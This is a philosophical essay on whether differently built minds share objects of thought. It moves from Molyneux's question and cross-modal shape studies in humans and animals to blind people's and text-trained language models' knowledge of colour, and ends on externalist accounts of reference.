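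Understanding a structural fact is also different from finding out whether it is true. Researchers can test which echoes a bat confuses and draw a map that places those echoes close together. But a machine that sorted echoes might produce the same map, and we wouldn't conclude that it had experiences arranged that way. We can read the bat's map as a description of its experience only if we assume that the bat has experience and that echoes it easily confuses also seem alike to it. Lee himself holds that no amount of physical information about a creature settles how its experience is structured.

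The assumption is reasonable for a mammal, and Nagel seems happy to make it. Carolyn Ristau had described what scientists had since learned about animal experience, including the work of Donald Griffin, the zoologist who discovered echolocation in bats. In a 2024 reply, Nagel complained that she presented him as saying we can know nothing about what it is like to be a bat. He said these findings were exactly the kind he had hoped for.

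### A mind that lacks an experience

Some people are born unable to feel pain. A woman with this condition can still think about her brother's toothache. She can wonder whether it has got worse since breakfast, believe that it has, and find out from him that she was wrong. She may know that a toothache is more like an earache than like an itch, and that he badly wants to be rid of it. These thoughts are about his pain and not some substitute for it, such as his groaning, because she knows that he might groan without being in pain.

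Philosophers disagree about what she is missing. Lewis would say she lacks an ability, while Jackson in 1982 would have said she lacks knowledge of a fact. On the view that Mary gains a second meaning, this person lacks one way of thinking about something she can already think about in other ways. Philosophers also disagree about whether she could partly imagine the pain, perhaps by starting from nausea, which she can feel and, as with pain, wants to stop. But all of these views allow her to think about the toothache.

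A philosophical zombie, which behaves as we do but has no experiences, would be in a different position. Lee thinks a zombie could probably form concepts that refer to experiences, for instance as whatever state makes people hold their jaws and ring the dentist. But he doubts that it could think of them as experiences, even in the thinnest sense, because it would have no idea that there is anything it is like to be in such a state. The woman who can't feel pain has that idea from her other experiences. It is harder to say whether a zombie could get it from listening to us. It could repeat our claim that pain feels like something and draw the right conclusions from it. But if thinking of a state as an experience requires having had one, the zombie wouldn't understand the claim, even though it might be referring to the same pain we do.

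## One shape known by touch, sight and echo

Only you can feel your toothache, but anyone can find out that a box is a cube by looking at it or running a hand over its edges. Colour seems to be perceptible only by sight, while shape can be perceived by several senses, perhaps including some that most people lack, since bats and dolphins explore things with sonar and some fish do so with electricity. This makes shape the best candidate for an object that differently built perceivers can share. But we still need a reason to think that the cube we see and the cube we feel are the same object, and some philosophers have denied that they are.

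### Molyneux's question

In 1688 William Molyneux, an Irish scientist and politician whose wife had lost her sight in the first year of their marriage, sent a problem to the English philosopher John Locke. Locke didn't reply, but five years later Molyneux sent him a simpler version, which Locke printed in the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694). Suppose a man born blind has learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If he gains his sight and sees both on a table, can he say which is which before he touches them?

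Molyneux thought not, and Locke agreed. The man knows how the corner of a cube presses on his hand, but he hasn't yet learned how something that feels that way must look. Locke's answer is a little surprising, because he counted shape among the ideas we get from more than one sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Problem*, many scholars think a "yes" would have fit the rest of his philosophy better.

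In 1709 George Berkeley gave a more radical "no". He held that a seen square and a felt square are different kinds of thing, and that they share a name only because experience has taught us to expect one when we meet the other. Locke thought the man would see a property he already knew by touch but at first fail to recognise it, whereas Berkeley thought he would see a different property. On Berkeley's view, blind and sighted people can still talk about the same objects, because what we see serves mainly as a sign of what we could touch. When a blind carpenter and a sighted one discuss whether a table top is square, they can both be talking about how it would feel.

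Leibniz answered "yes", provided the man knew that one object was a cube and the other a sphere, and had time to get used to seeing. The man could then work out which was which, because a sphere is the same all round and a cube has corners. Leibniz also imagined a blind man and a paralysed man who had each learned geometry, one by touch and the other by sight. He thought their geometries would have to agree and rest on the same ideas, although the men had no images in common.

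### Evans and the space in which we act

The British philosopher Gareth Evans defended a "yes" without relying on that kind of inference, in a paper that appeared in 1985, after his death. Drawing on the account in *Newly Sighted Perceivers and the Relation Between Sight and Touch*, we can set out his argument like this:

1. Touch presents a shape by presenting where its parts lie in relation to the perceiver's body.
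2. Sight does the same.
3. In both cases, directions such as left, right, near and far are tied to what the perceiver would do, such as reach or turn.
4. So sight and touch place things in a single space, the one in which the perceiver acts.
5. So someone who can recognise a square by touch already has the concept she needs to recognise one by sight.

Steps 3 and 4 are plausible. Whether you see a wasp by your left hand or feel one there, you pull the same hand away, without first translating a seen left into a felt left. Step 5 is harder to accept. You could point correctly at each of seven stars without noticing that they form a plough, and a newly sighted man might know where each corner of the cube was without noticing that they made a cube. The argument may show only that sight and touch give the same information about where things are.

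Evans thought an experiment could count against his view more easily than for it. If the man got the right answer, it might be because seeing a square brought the feel of one to mind, though he saw no reason to connect them. But if the man could see the shapes properly, had plenty of time to think, and still couldn't name them, Evans would have to give up his view.

### Five patients in India

Doctors in rich countries usually treat curable blindness in infancy, so people like Molyneux's man are rare there. Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and their colleagues found five of them, aged 8 to 17, through Project Prakash, a programme that treats blind children in India. Four were born with dense cataracts and one with clouded corneas. Before surgery they could tell light from dark but couldn't make out shapes.

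Within two days of the first operation, each patient examined a solid shape from a children's set and then tried to pick it out from a pair. The researchers had 20 pairs and made the shapes large to reduce the effect of blurred vision. Patients chose correctly 98% of the time when they felt both the first shape and the pair, and 92% when they saw both. When they felt the first shape and then saw the pair, they scored 58%, compared with the 50% that guessing would give.

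The researchers were able to retest three of the patients, one after five days, one after a week and one after almost five months. Nobody had trained the patients in between, but they now matched felt shapes to seen ones about 80% of the time, as Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See* reports.

The first result favours Locke, who had spoken only of what the man could say "at first sight". Berkeley, who thought that seen and felt shapes have nothing in common, could still accept the result of the retest, in which the patients succeeded with shapes they hadn't met in the earlier test. They wouldn't have needed to learn the connection for each shape separately if, as Held and his colleagues suggest, they had learned to connect simpler features, such as corners, edges and curves. In the same way, someone who has learned an alphabet can read words she has never seen before, even though letters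 don't resemble sounds.

### Whether the patients could see the shapes

Schwenkler (2012), in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, objects that the patients may have failed because they saw poorly, not because they lacked a link between the senses. Their 92% score in matching one seen object to another doesn't prove that they saw solid shapes. They might have matched the number of lines, or the look of the object from one angle, as you could match two copies of a photograph without knowing what was in it. Schwenkler thinks that to compare a seen cube with a felt one, they needed to see its shape in a way that didn't depend on the angle.

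*Newly Sighted Perceivers* collects evidence that people who gain sight late have this difficulty. One man, known as M.M., lost his sight at three and got it back forty years later. He could name simple flat shapes, but more than a decade after the operation he still did no better than chance at matching solid shapes turned in depth. In another study, eleven patients could find the odd item in a display when it differed in colour, size or flat outline, but not when it differed in solid shape. Newly sighted people have also mistaken the shaded part of a ball for a separate object.

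This makes Schwenkler's objection plausible, but it also makes the retest puzzling. If patients like these rarely learn to see solid shape well, the three who improved probably hadn't learned to within a week, yet by then two of them could match what they had felt to what they saw. So the task doesn't seem to require the kind of vision that Schwenkler says they lacked. He could reply that they passed by matching corners to corners, which is less than recognising a cube. But if so, neither the failure nor the later success would be much evidence of whether a cube known by touch looks familiar.

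One proposed fix is to replace solid objects with raised line drawings, so that patients wouldn't need to see depth. *Multimodal theories of recognition and their relation to Molyneux's question* supports the idea, while *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux’s Question Empirically* argues that it has its own problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the timing of the test as a paradox. Patients tested immediately can't see well enough, and patients who wait until they can see will have spent the time touching what they look at.

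Later work with patients like these suggests that some connections between the senses form more slowly. Most sighted people match a rounded outline to the nonsense word "bouba" and a spiky one to "kiki". *Visual experience shapes the Bouba-Kiki effect and the size-weight illusion* (2023) found no such preference in the first few months after cataract surgery, or in blind people who felt the shapes. Perhaps touch and sight connect more readily because both respond to corners, whereas corners don't sound like "kiki".

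### Newborns and chicks

Newborn babies have no damaged vision to recover from and have had little chance to learn. In the usual test, described in *What do We Know about Neonatal Cognition?*, a baby holds an object until she loses interest in it, then sees it alternate with an unfamiliar one. If she looks longer at one of them, she has presumably recognised the shape she held. Several studies report that babies do this within days of birth, though other researchers have found it hard to repeat an early version that used shaped dummies in the mouth. In 2007 Coralie Sann and Arlette Streri found that newborns recognised by sight a shape they had held, but did not recognise by touch a shape they had seen. Newborns mostly just grip objects, so they may learn too little about a shape by touch to recognise one they have seen.

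Chicks allow a stricter test, because researchers can keep them in the dark from hatching. In 2024 Elisabetta Versace and her colleagues raised chicks in darkness with either pointed or smooth objects. When the lights came on, the chicks could immediately tell by sight which kind they had lived with. So chicks, at least, can connect touch with sight before they have used the two senses together, though telling pointed objects from smooth ones is much simpler than recognising a cube.

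### Bees, bats, dolphins and electric fish

Most other animal experiments use adults that already have experience with all their senses, so they can't answer Molyneux's question. They do show that many kinds of animals can recognize a shape with one sense after learning it with another.

Solvi, Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Chittka, in *Bumble bees display cross-modal object recognition between visual and tactile senses* (2020), trained bumblebees to tell cubes from spheres. One shape held sugar water and the other held bitter quinine. Some bees learned by touch in the dark, and others learned by sight in the light, with a clear shield that kept them from touching the objects. The researchers then tested each group in the other group's condition, without food. Both groups spent more time than chance would predict on the shape that had held sugar water, though the preference was weaker than when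 bees were tested with the sense they had used in training. BBC Science Focus' *When bees can't see, the humble bumble can make do* compares this ability to how people feel for their keys at the bottom of a backpack.

Bees can transfer a pattern between some pairs of senses but not others. *Bumblebees distinguish floral scent patterns* reports that bumblebees that have learned a pattern of scented holes later prefer the same pattern when they see it. But *Cross-modal transfer in visual and nonvisual cues in bumblebees* found no transfer in either direction between patterns of warm spots and visual patterns. The bees could learn both kinds of pattern, so the failure was in connecting them.

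Egyptian fruit bats see well and also use sonar. Danilovich and Yovel (2019), in *Integrating vision and echolocation for navigation and perception in bats*, found that bats could classify objects by echo and then recognise them by sight. Transfer from sight to echo seems to have failed. When bats learned to tell a triangular object from a cylinder with both senses available, they relied only on vision, and they couldn't do the task in complete darkness. This needn't mean that transfer works only from echo to sight, because the bats may have been unable to tell these objects apart by echo, even if they remembered how they looked.

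In the best-known dolphin experiment, Adam Pack and Louis Herman used 16 shapes in eight pairs. The dolphin examined some by sonar, underwater in a box with an opaque front, and others by sight, in the air or on a television screen. She then chose the matching shape with the other sense. Pack and Herman reported in 1995 that she recognised the shapes at once in both directions, without learning them first. The only dolphin tested was Elele, an eight-year-old female, according to Discover's *Seeing With Sonar*.

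A single animal can show that something is possible, but not that it is typical. In *Echoic functional class formation by a bottlenose dolphin*, another dolphin learned by sonar to sort targets shaped like letters and numbers into two classes. It couldn't group the same targets by sight, and it showed no immediate transfer between the senses. That task was harder in one way, because the classes were arbitrary. A dolphin could recognise a target by both sonar and sight and still not remember which class it belonged to.

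The African fish *Gnathonemus petersii* can sense objects electrically, which humans cannot do. An organ near its tail produces weak pulses that surround the fish with an electric field. A nearby object distorts this field, and receptors in the skin detect the distortion, which carries information about the object's shape, size and position. In *Cross-modal object recognition and dynamic weighting of sensory inputs in a fish*, Schumacher, Burt De Perera and colleagues (2016) trained these fish to choose between objects using either sight or the electric sense, then tested them with the other. According to *The Mormyrid Optic Tectum Is a Topographic Interface for Active Electrolocation*, the objects had the same volume but different shapes, and the fish recognised them whichever sense they had learned with. This is impressive because, according to *Weakly electric fish use self-generated motion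 to discriminate object shape*, it is very hard to get them to recognise a nearby object by sight when the electric sense is available.

Blind people who use tongue clicks as sonar can do something similar. In *Object recognition via echoes* (2024), blind expert echolocators examined unfamiliar objects by echo and then picked them out by touch with better-than-chance accuracy.

### What a successful match shows

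A bee could pass the cube-and-sphere test by noticing only whether an object had corners. It could also have learned earlier in life that things that feel sharp tend to look a certain way. So its success doesn't show that it has a single idea of a cube that it uses for both touch and sight. In Queen Mary University of London's *Bumblebees can experience an object using one sense and later recognise it*, Solvi herself cautions that bees don't necessarily experience the world as we do.

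Psychologists speak of a common code when two senses record shape in the same way, so that the records can be compared directly. A learned link would instead connect two different kinds of record. The best evidence for a common code comes from sighted adults. *Newly Sighted Perceivers* describes an experiment by Simon Lacey and colleagues in which people studied four objects built from rectangular blocks, then identified which one they were being shown or handed. When they used the same sense throughout, they did better if the object was in the same orientation as before. When they switched senses, orientation made no difference. This suggests that both senses eventually represent an object by the arrangement of its parts (a long block with a short one across the end, say) rather than by its orientation relative to the viewer.

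That supports the idea of a common code but not Evans's version of it, because his shared space is centred on the perceiver's body. Evans could say that he was describing how we experience shapes, and that Lacey's experiment measured how we remember them.

Sighted people find it easier to spot an odd shape among squares or rectangles than among irregular four-sided figures. In *Sensitivity to Geometric Shape Regularity Emerges Independently of Vision*, Adriano, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2025) gave people blind from birth a touch version of this task, and concluded that the sensitivity doesn't depend on having seen. So touch and sight can lead to some of the same geometry even in people who never had the chance to learn a link between them, much as Leibniz supposed.

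If touch and sight share a code for shape, someone who attends to a felt square and a seen square and makes no mistakes can't seriously wonder whether they are the same shape, but she can if the two senses are merely linked. *Newly Sighted Perceivers* argues that studying newly sighted patients can't show which is true of the rest of us, because their sight and touch both present shapes differently from ours. For example, blindfolded sighted people recognise a square by touch faster when it is in its usual orientation, while people blind from birth are equally fast when it isn't.

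Neither answer would settle whether the senses have a common object. If the patients had only a learned link, they would have learned that the thing with this look was the thing with that feel, as a schoolchild learns that the victor at Jena lost at Waterloo, and this would still be true of one thing. A common code wouldn't prove a common object either, since two people can write in the same language about different things. In the bee experiment, we know that the felt cube and the seen cube had the same shape because the researchers made them that way. The experiment assumes a common object and tests what the bee can do with it.

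### Husserl on one thing and several senses

So we need another reason to think that sight and touch reach the same thing, and Husserl offers one. In his 1907 lectures *Thing and Space*, and in the manuscripts published after his death as *Ideas II*, he describes how a thing presents itself in several sense fields. A sense field is everything one sense presents at a time, such as all that is now in view. When we see and touch a box, we experience its brown color and its roughness as spread over the same surface, not as belonging to two boxes that happen to coincide. Each sense shows us only part of what belongs to that surface.

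Movement connects these fields. The way the box looks changes with your steps as you walk round it, and the way it feels changes with your hand's movement along it. When you reach for the back edge, which you can't see, you already expect to feel it. In Husserl's terms, sight leaves this expectation empty and touch can fulfil it. The man looking for his inkpot could find it in the dark, and he would be feeling the same inkpot he had been thinking of. The electric fish seem to depend on something similar, since they work out an object's shape by moving their bodies past it.

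Berkeley could say that all this describes a very reliable correlation between two things. But a straight stick half under water looks bent and feels straight, and we say that our eyes have misled us about the stick. If the seen stick and the felt stick were different objects, one could be bent and the other straight, and there would be nothing to correct. Berkeley's answer was that we see a bent shape correctly, and go wrong only in expecting to feel one if we take the stick out of the water. This is consistent, but it requires giving up the ordinary idea that the senses can disagree. He also has to treat every agreement between sight and touch as a separate fact about how two kinds of thing go together, when a single stick would explain them all.

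In §18 of *Ideas II*, Husserl allows that different subjects could have entirely different senses, provided they could still understand one another and share a common nature. He rules out a subject that lacks every sense and still has a world of things. So his account of things in space doesn't require human senses. This weakens the argument against shared objects, which depends on some of our objects being available in person only to minds structured like ours. Shape seems to be available through sight, touch, sonar and electric sensing, though each reveals only a side or a stretch of it at a time.

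For Husserl, though, a thing counts as one *for* a perceiver only if the perceiver connects what its different senses present, and the experiments show that this doesn't always happen. The bumblebees learned a pattern of warm spots and could learn the same pattern by sight, but they treated the two as unrelated. Like the schoolchild before the history lesson, they had met the same thing twice without realizing it was the same.

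## Colour as known by blind people and by text-trained models

People born blind can learn the shape of a box by touch, but they have to learn about colour mostly from what others say. Their knowledge of colour shows how far description can replace perception.

Experiments by the neuroscientist Marina Bedny's group suggest that blind people may have a deeper understanding of colour even when they haven't memorised the colours of particular things. Many people still find the opposite view natural. As Bedny describes it in a National Eye Institute release (2021), a blind person can memorise that tomatoes are red but misses any deeper understanding of colour. Locke expected even less from description. He thought a blind man might learn to say that marigolds are yellow and suppose that "yellow" meant how they feel.

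### Sorting thirty animals

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Each participant sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, first by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour, making as many piles as they liked.

The researchers counted how many people in each group had put each pair of animals in the same pile. They compared the groups using a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of results put the pairs in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation between blind and sighted people was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people made a white pile with the polar bear, the sheep and the swan, and a pink one with the pig and the flamingo. The blind participants' results showed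 no such piles, and they didn't agree much with one another either.

Blind people's weaker performance on colour wasn't because colours are hard to describe. Sighted people labelled their colour piles with a word or two and mostly chose the same words, but their labels for the shape piles were long and varied. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour and worst on shape.

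Kim and colleagues think the blind participants worked out what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. In another task, participants heard three names and chose the animal with the most different shape. Given a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich, most sighted people chose the parrot, but 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half the blind participants said hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. And 55% said sharks have scales, which is true, although most sighted people said skin because the scales are too fine to see easily. This reasoning works less well for colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white but not closely related.

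Locke's writings suggest another explanation. When a blind woman hears that a statue is round, she can connect the word with round things she has felt, but she can connect "white" only with other words. Kim and colleagues accept that their results don't rule this out. But blind people can learn the colours of particular things. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that her dog was golden, that grass was green and that only eyes can detect colour. People probably talk to a child about her dog more often than about rhinos, which may explain why Kelli knew its colour.

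People can also know an object's colour without using it to classify the object. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* mentions an earlier study in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. This seems reasonable, since colour is not much help to someone who identifies food by touch.

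### Why two bananas have the same colour

Two years later, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) looked at what people understand about colour beyond such facts in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. Twenty people blind from birth and 19 sighted people took part in three experiments, as Barratt (2021) explains in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*.

In the first, participants named a common colour for each of 54 objects and judged whether two objects of that kind would have the same colour. Only half the blind participants said bananas are yellow, while nearly all the sighted ones did. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to have the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books. So a blind person could be wrong about the colour of bananas and still know that bananas tend to be the same colour.

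The second experiment used objects that nobody had heard of, which makes it less likely that the blind participants were relying only on what they had heard people say about things like red strawberries and red stop signs. Participants imagined exploring a remote island where they found things such as a green gem that the islanders used for power. They then guessed whether the next gem of that kind would also be green. Blind and sighted people again gave similar answers, which depended on whether the thing was natural and whether its colour had a use.

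The third experiment asked participants to explain why things have the colours they do. Some blind and some sighted participants explained the colour of plants by processes such as photosynthesis. For objects like stop signs, about half of each group mentioned convention and a quarter mentioned visibility. IPM's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) reports that one blind participant thought polar bears were black to absorb heat and stay warm. This is wrong about their fur, though the skin underneath is black. The explanation is still sensible, and a sighted person who knows that polar bears are white may not be able to explain why.

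In Husserl's terms, these participants mean colours "emptily", without seeing them. Their thoughts still have enough content that someone who sees the object could confirm or correct them. The samples were small, and the participants grew up among sighted people who talk about colour all the time, so we can't assume that description would work as well everywhere.

### Colour knowledge in the brain

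When sighted people recall the colour of a rose, they use parts of the brain that also help them see colour. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* reviews evidence for this, including cases of patients who lost their knowledge of object colours after damage to an area that included these parts. People born blind must store what they know about colour in some other way.

In 2020 Xiaoying Wang and colleagues compared the brain activity of blind and sighted people as they used their knowledge of the colours of objects. Some regions supported this knowledge only in the sighted group, but one region, near the front of the left temporal lobe, supported it in both. Wang and colleagues concluded that the brain has at least two forms of knowledge about objects, one from the senses and one from language and reasoning. Sighted people have both, so they share the form of colour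 knowledge that blind people rely on.

*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes a study in which sighted and blind people judged how alike red, yellow and blue were while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Activity reflected how similar the colours were in a colour area of the visual cortex in sighted people, and in regions associated with language in blind people. This counts against the idea that blind people understand colours mainly by mapping them onto another sense, as Locke's blind man did when he compared scarlet to the sound of a trumpet.

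The boundary between the two forms may not be sharp. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* concludes that the visual cortex needs a connection with the language system to store object knowledge. But Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024) found that monkeys' brains represent the colours of objects even though monkeys have no developed language system (*Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*). In any case, a difference in where the brain stores this knowledge doesn't show that blind and sighted people are thinking about different colours.

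### Distances between four colours

Knowing which animals are white is different from knowing how white compares with other colours. Researchers study the second kind of knowledge by asking people how alike various colours are. The answers give a similarity structure, the pattern of how alike or different a person judges items to be.

Suppose two people, one sighted and one blind from birth, rate how different four colours are, from 0 for identical to 10 for as different as possible. The numbers here are invented.

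| Pair | Sighted person | Blind person |
|---|---:|---:|
| Red and orange | 2 | 1 |
| Green and blue | 4 | 3 |
| Orange and green | 7 | 6 |
| Red and green | 8 | 5 |
| Red and blue | 9 | 8 |
| Orange and blue | 10 | 7 |

No two ratings match, but the blind person may just be reluctant to use high numbers. We can allow for this by comparing the order of the pairs:

1. From most alike to least, the sighted person's order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, following the rows of the table.
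2. The blind person's ratings give those same rows the positions 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 5.
3. Four pairs have moved by one place each, so the squared differences add up to 4.
4. For *n* pairs, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ *n*(*n*² − 1). Here that is 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89.

So the two people agree closely about which colours are alike, though their ratings differ. Kim and colleagues note in their 2019 paper that several studies have found that blind adults know red and orange resemble each other and differ from blue and green. Blind people can therefore know how colours are related while disagreeing with sighted people about the colours of animals.

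Language seems to pass on even odd associations between colours and other qualities. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

The table leaves out how the colours look, just as Lee's structural facts leave out what an alien's sensations feel like, so Jackson's Mary could have completed it in her room. It would take a separate argument to show whether matching structure determines what the judgments are about.

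### Colours learned from text

A text-trained model learns only from written text, without images, sound or a body. That text contains plenty about colour, much of it written by sighted people. By 2024 researchers had shown that language models could reproduce much of what people know about colour. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, cite work in which models trained on text gave red as the colour of strawberries and placed red closer to orange than to green. Raja Marjieh and colleagues found in 2024 that similarity judgments from OpenAI's GPT models recovered the colour wheel. They also found that training a model on images didn't necessarily make its judgments of visual material more like people's.

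Smaller models sometimes called bananas green, a mistake blind people don't seem to make. People seldom write that a banana is yellow but may well mention when one is green, so unusual colours can appear in text more often than usual ones. Larger models mostly avoid this mistake. Hauptman and colleagues report that GPT-4 gave brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. On questions like these, a model can do better than many people born blind.

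They also tested knowledge that is harder to look up by asking how many colours an object was likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. Nineteen people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 all estimated more colours for objects whose colours serve a purpose, such as attracting children or telling sweets apart.

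Forty of the sighted participants served as a reference group. On average, the other sighted participants' answers correlated with this group's at 0.72, and the blind participants' answers at 0.59. GPT-4's answers correlated with those of individual blind and sighted people at 0.50. So on this task, blind people's answers were closer than GPT-4's to those of sighted people, although GPT-4 is more accurate than blind people about the colours of particular animals.

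Another comparison used the difference within each pair, which was six if someone gave the fairy-tale book eight colours and the manual two. GPT-4's differences correlated at 0.60 with blind people's but at only 0.23 with sighted people's, and the weaker correlation could be due to chance. Blind and sighted people's differences correlated at 0.51. Perhaps GPT-4 resembled the blind participants because both had learned about these objects from language, but the evidence comes from one model and 30 pairs.

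The explanations differed too. A blind participant said fairy-tale books are for children, and colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4 gave a similar reason for the fairy-tale book, but explained its answer about the manual by saying, "Most I've seen usually have a base color". Sighted participants also appealed to what they had seen. GPT-4 probably learned to explain answers this way from people's writing, as Claude probably learned to say it had carried the 1.

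### Which models had seen images

Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text. Xu, Peng and colleagues count GPT-4 among models also trained on images (*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, 2025). A version that accepts only text could still have been trained on images, so GPT-4's results are uncertain evidence of what a model can learn from text alone.

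Xu and colleagues compared four models, classing GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM as trained on text, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini as trained on text and images. Each model rated about 4,400 words, following the same instructions as thousands of people in two earlier surveys. Some questions, such as how exciting the idea of a flower is, had no direct connection with the senses. Others were about how much people experience a flower by smelling it, or through movements of the torso.

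The models' average ratings correlated with people's at above 0.50 on most of the questions without a direct sensory or motor element, and less strongly on questions about the senses and movement. The researchers also tested whether each run of a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. This table shows the number of questions on which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

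| Model | Training data | Other features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues found that the models with visual training were closer to people on visual questions and on related ones, such as how easy a word is to picture, as we would expect if images helped. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and by this measure Gemini did no better than PaLM on questions about the senses. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, still think comparisons like these can help separate what people learn through their senses from what they learn from language.

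The gap between models and people on the senses also depends on how we measure it. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is more like noodles once we consider taste and appearance. Xu and colleagues therefore used all the questions about the senses together to compare how similar the words were to one another for people and for models. The two OpenAI models agreed with people only slightly less on the senses than on features that involve neither the senses nor movement, but far less on movement. The two Google models agreed with people much less on both the senses and movement.

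None of these questions is about the colour of anything. People can agree that we experience tomatoes mainly by sight but disagree about what colour ripe ones are. So the study supports a general claim about sensory and motor knowledge, but it provides little evidence about knowledge of colour.

### What further training changed

Some of the gap may come from the rating task. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave similar questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that can accept images. Its similarity structure at first correlated with people's at only 0.19. On the question about vision, its ratings had almost no correlation with people's (−0.08).

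The researchers then trained the model further on human ratings of about 2,400 English words and tested it on other words. The correlation for similarity structure rose to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the correlation for English words to 0.58, so the model had learned more than how English speakers rate particular words. Training on questions and answers about the senses helped much less.

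This further training gave the model only numbers. The model may already have had the relevant information without using it in its ratings, or it may have learned a general pattern in how people answer. Either way, a poor score before training is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge of the senses, and a good score afterwards is no evidence that it has had sensory experience. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* adds that the poor results came from tests of words in isolation, without a sentence to show which meaning was intended.

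The models in these tests are now old, and no comparable test against human colour judgments seems to have appeared for a model released in 2026. Testing a current leading model wouldn't necessarily show what a model can learn from text alone, since many leading models also learn from images.

### What blind people have besides descriptions

Blind people and language models both learn about colour from language, but how well each does depends on the question. GPT-4 knows the colours of obscure animals, while blind people come closer than GPT-4 to sighted people's estimates of how colourful an object is, a difference that a single score for colour knowledge would hide. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that people born blind reason from what an object is for, but leave open whether the model does the same or relies on its far larger memory of text.

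Blind people also bring more than words to these tasks. A blind woman can't see that a mug is red, but she perceives the mug itself through touch and hearing when she holds it, drinks from it or hears where it is. She knows what it is for a surface to have a quality that one of her senses detects, such as roughness, which gives her a starting point when people tell her that surfaces also have colours. She may also have noticed that a black car gets hotter in the sun than a white one.

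A blind person can act on what she knows about colour and find out if she is wrong. If a friend asks for the red mug and she hands over the blue one, the friend will tell her. She can also ask someone whether her socks match, or use a phone that reads colours aloud. Her conversations about colour are therefore about particular objects that she and sighted people can both handle. A text-trained model may have been trained on thousands of such conversations, and people can correct its answers, but its only access to the mug is through what people write about it.

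It isn't clear how much these advantages contribute to blind people's success on colour questions. The text-trained models did especially badly on movement, which blind people know from their own actions, so we can't assume that blind people would have given ratings like the models'. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* finds that blind people share much of what sighted people know about objects and animals, but differ in details that fit their own experience of sensing and acting. Blind people are therefore an imperfect guide to what a mind could learn from text alone.

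Blind people can think about colour without having seen any, just as the woman who can't feel pain can wonder about her brother's toothache. A blind participant who says that polar bears are black is mistaken about their colour, so she must be thinking about it. Lack of colour experience alone therefore can't show that a model is unable to think about colour. Someone who wants to exclude models needs a further reason, such as that they don't share a world with the people whose words they learned. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* similarly argues that lacking such a connection to the world doesn't automatically rule out a language model as a model of the mind.

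A supporter of the dependence claim could reply that colour could in principle be present to a blind person, if surgeons repaired her eyes or gave her new ones, and that her thoughts about colour therefore satisfy the claim. But engineers can also give a language model a camera and train it on images. If new eyes count as a possibility for the same person, we need a reason why a camera doesn't count as one for the same model. One possible reason is that a camera wouldn't give the model any experience of colour, but that rests on a view about machine consciousness that none of these experiments tests.

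## Whether a language model's words refer to what ours refer to

Suppose someone asks a language model trained only on text why her pasta took so long to cook at a ski lodge, and it answers, "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain." This is true, since water boils at about 90°C at 3,000 metres. But she learns something about water from this answer only if the word "water" in it refers to water, and the model has never seen, drunk or boiled any.

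Whether a language model's word "water" refers to water is a separate question from whether the model refers to water by using it. A singer who has learned an Italian aria by ear may sing "acqua" without knowing what it means. The word still refers to water, even if the singer isn't talking about water. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) is mainly about whether the words refer.

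### How a word gets its reference

Marks can look like a sentence without meaning anything. In an example Mandelkern and Linzen adapt from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, ants at a picnic happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a logic student called Luke texts you the same words. Luke has said something false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, not Peano, but the ants haven't said anything at all.

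Luke's knowledge of Peano does not explain the difference. Suppose he had never heard of Peano until he read that one false sentence. His only real belief about Peano would then be false of Peano and true of Gödel. If a name referred to whoever best fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke would be referring to Gödel and his text would be true. Yet we naturally say that he is wrong about Peano.

Putnam and Saul Kripke used cases like this in the 1970s to argue that reference depends partly on things outside the speaker's mind, a view called externalism. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever give an introduction to it in their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*. On Kripke's account, people give something a name, others pick the name up, and each new speaker means to use it for the same thing. Luke's use of "Peano" traces back through such a chain to Peano, so on this account it refers to Peano whatever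 Luke believes about him.

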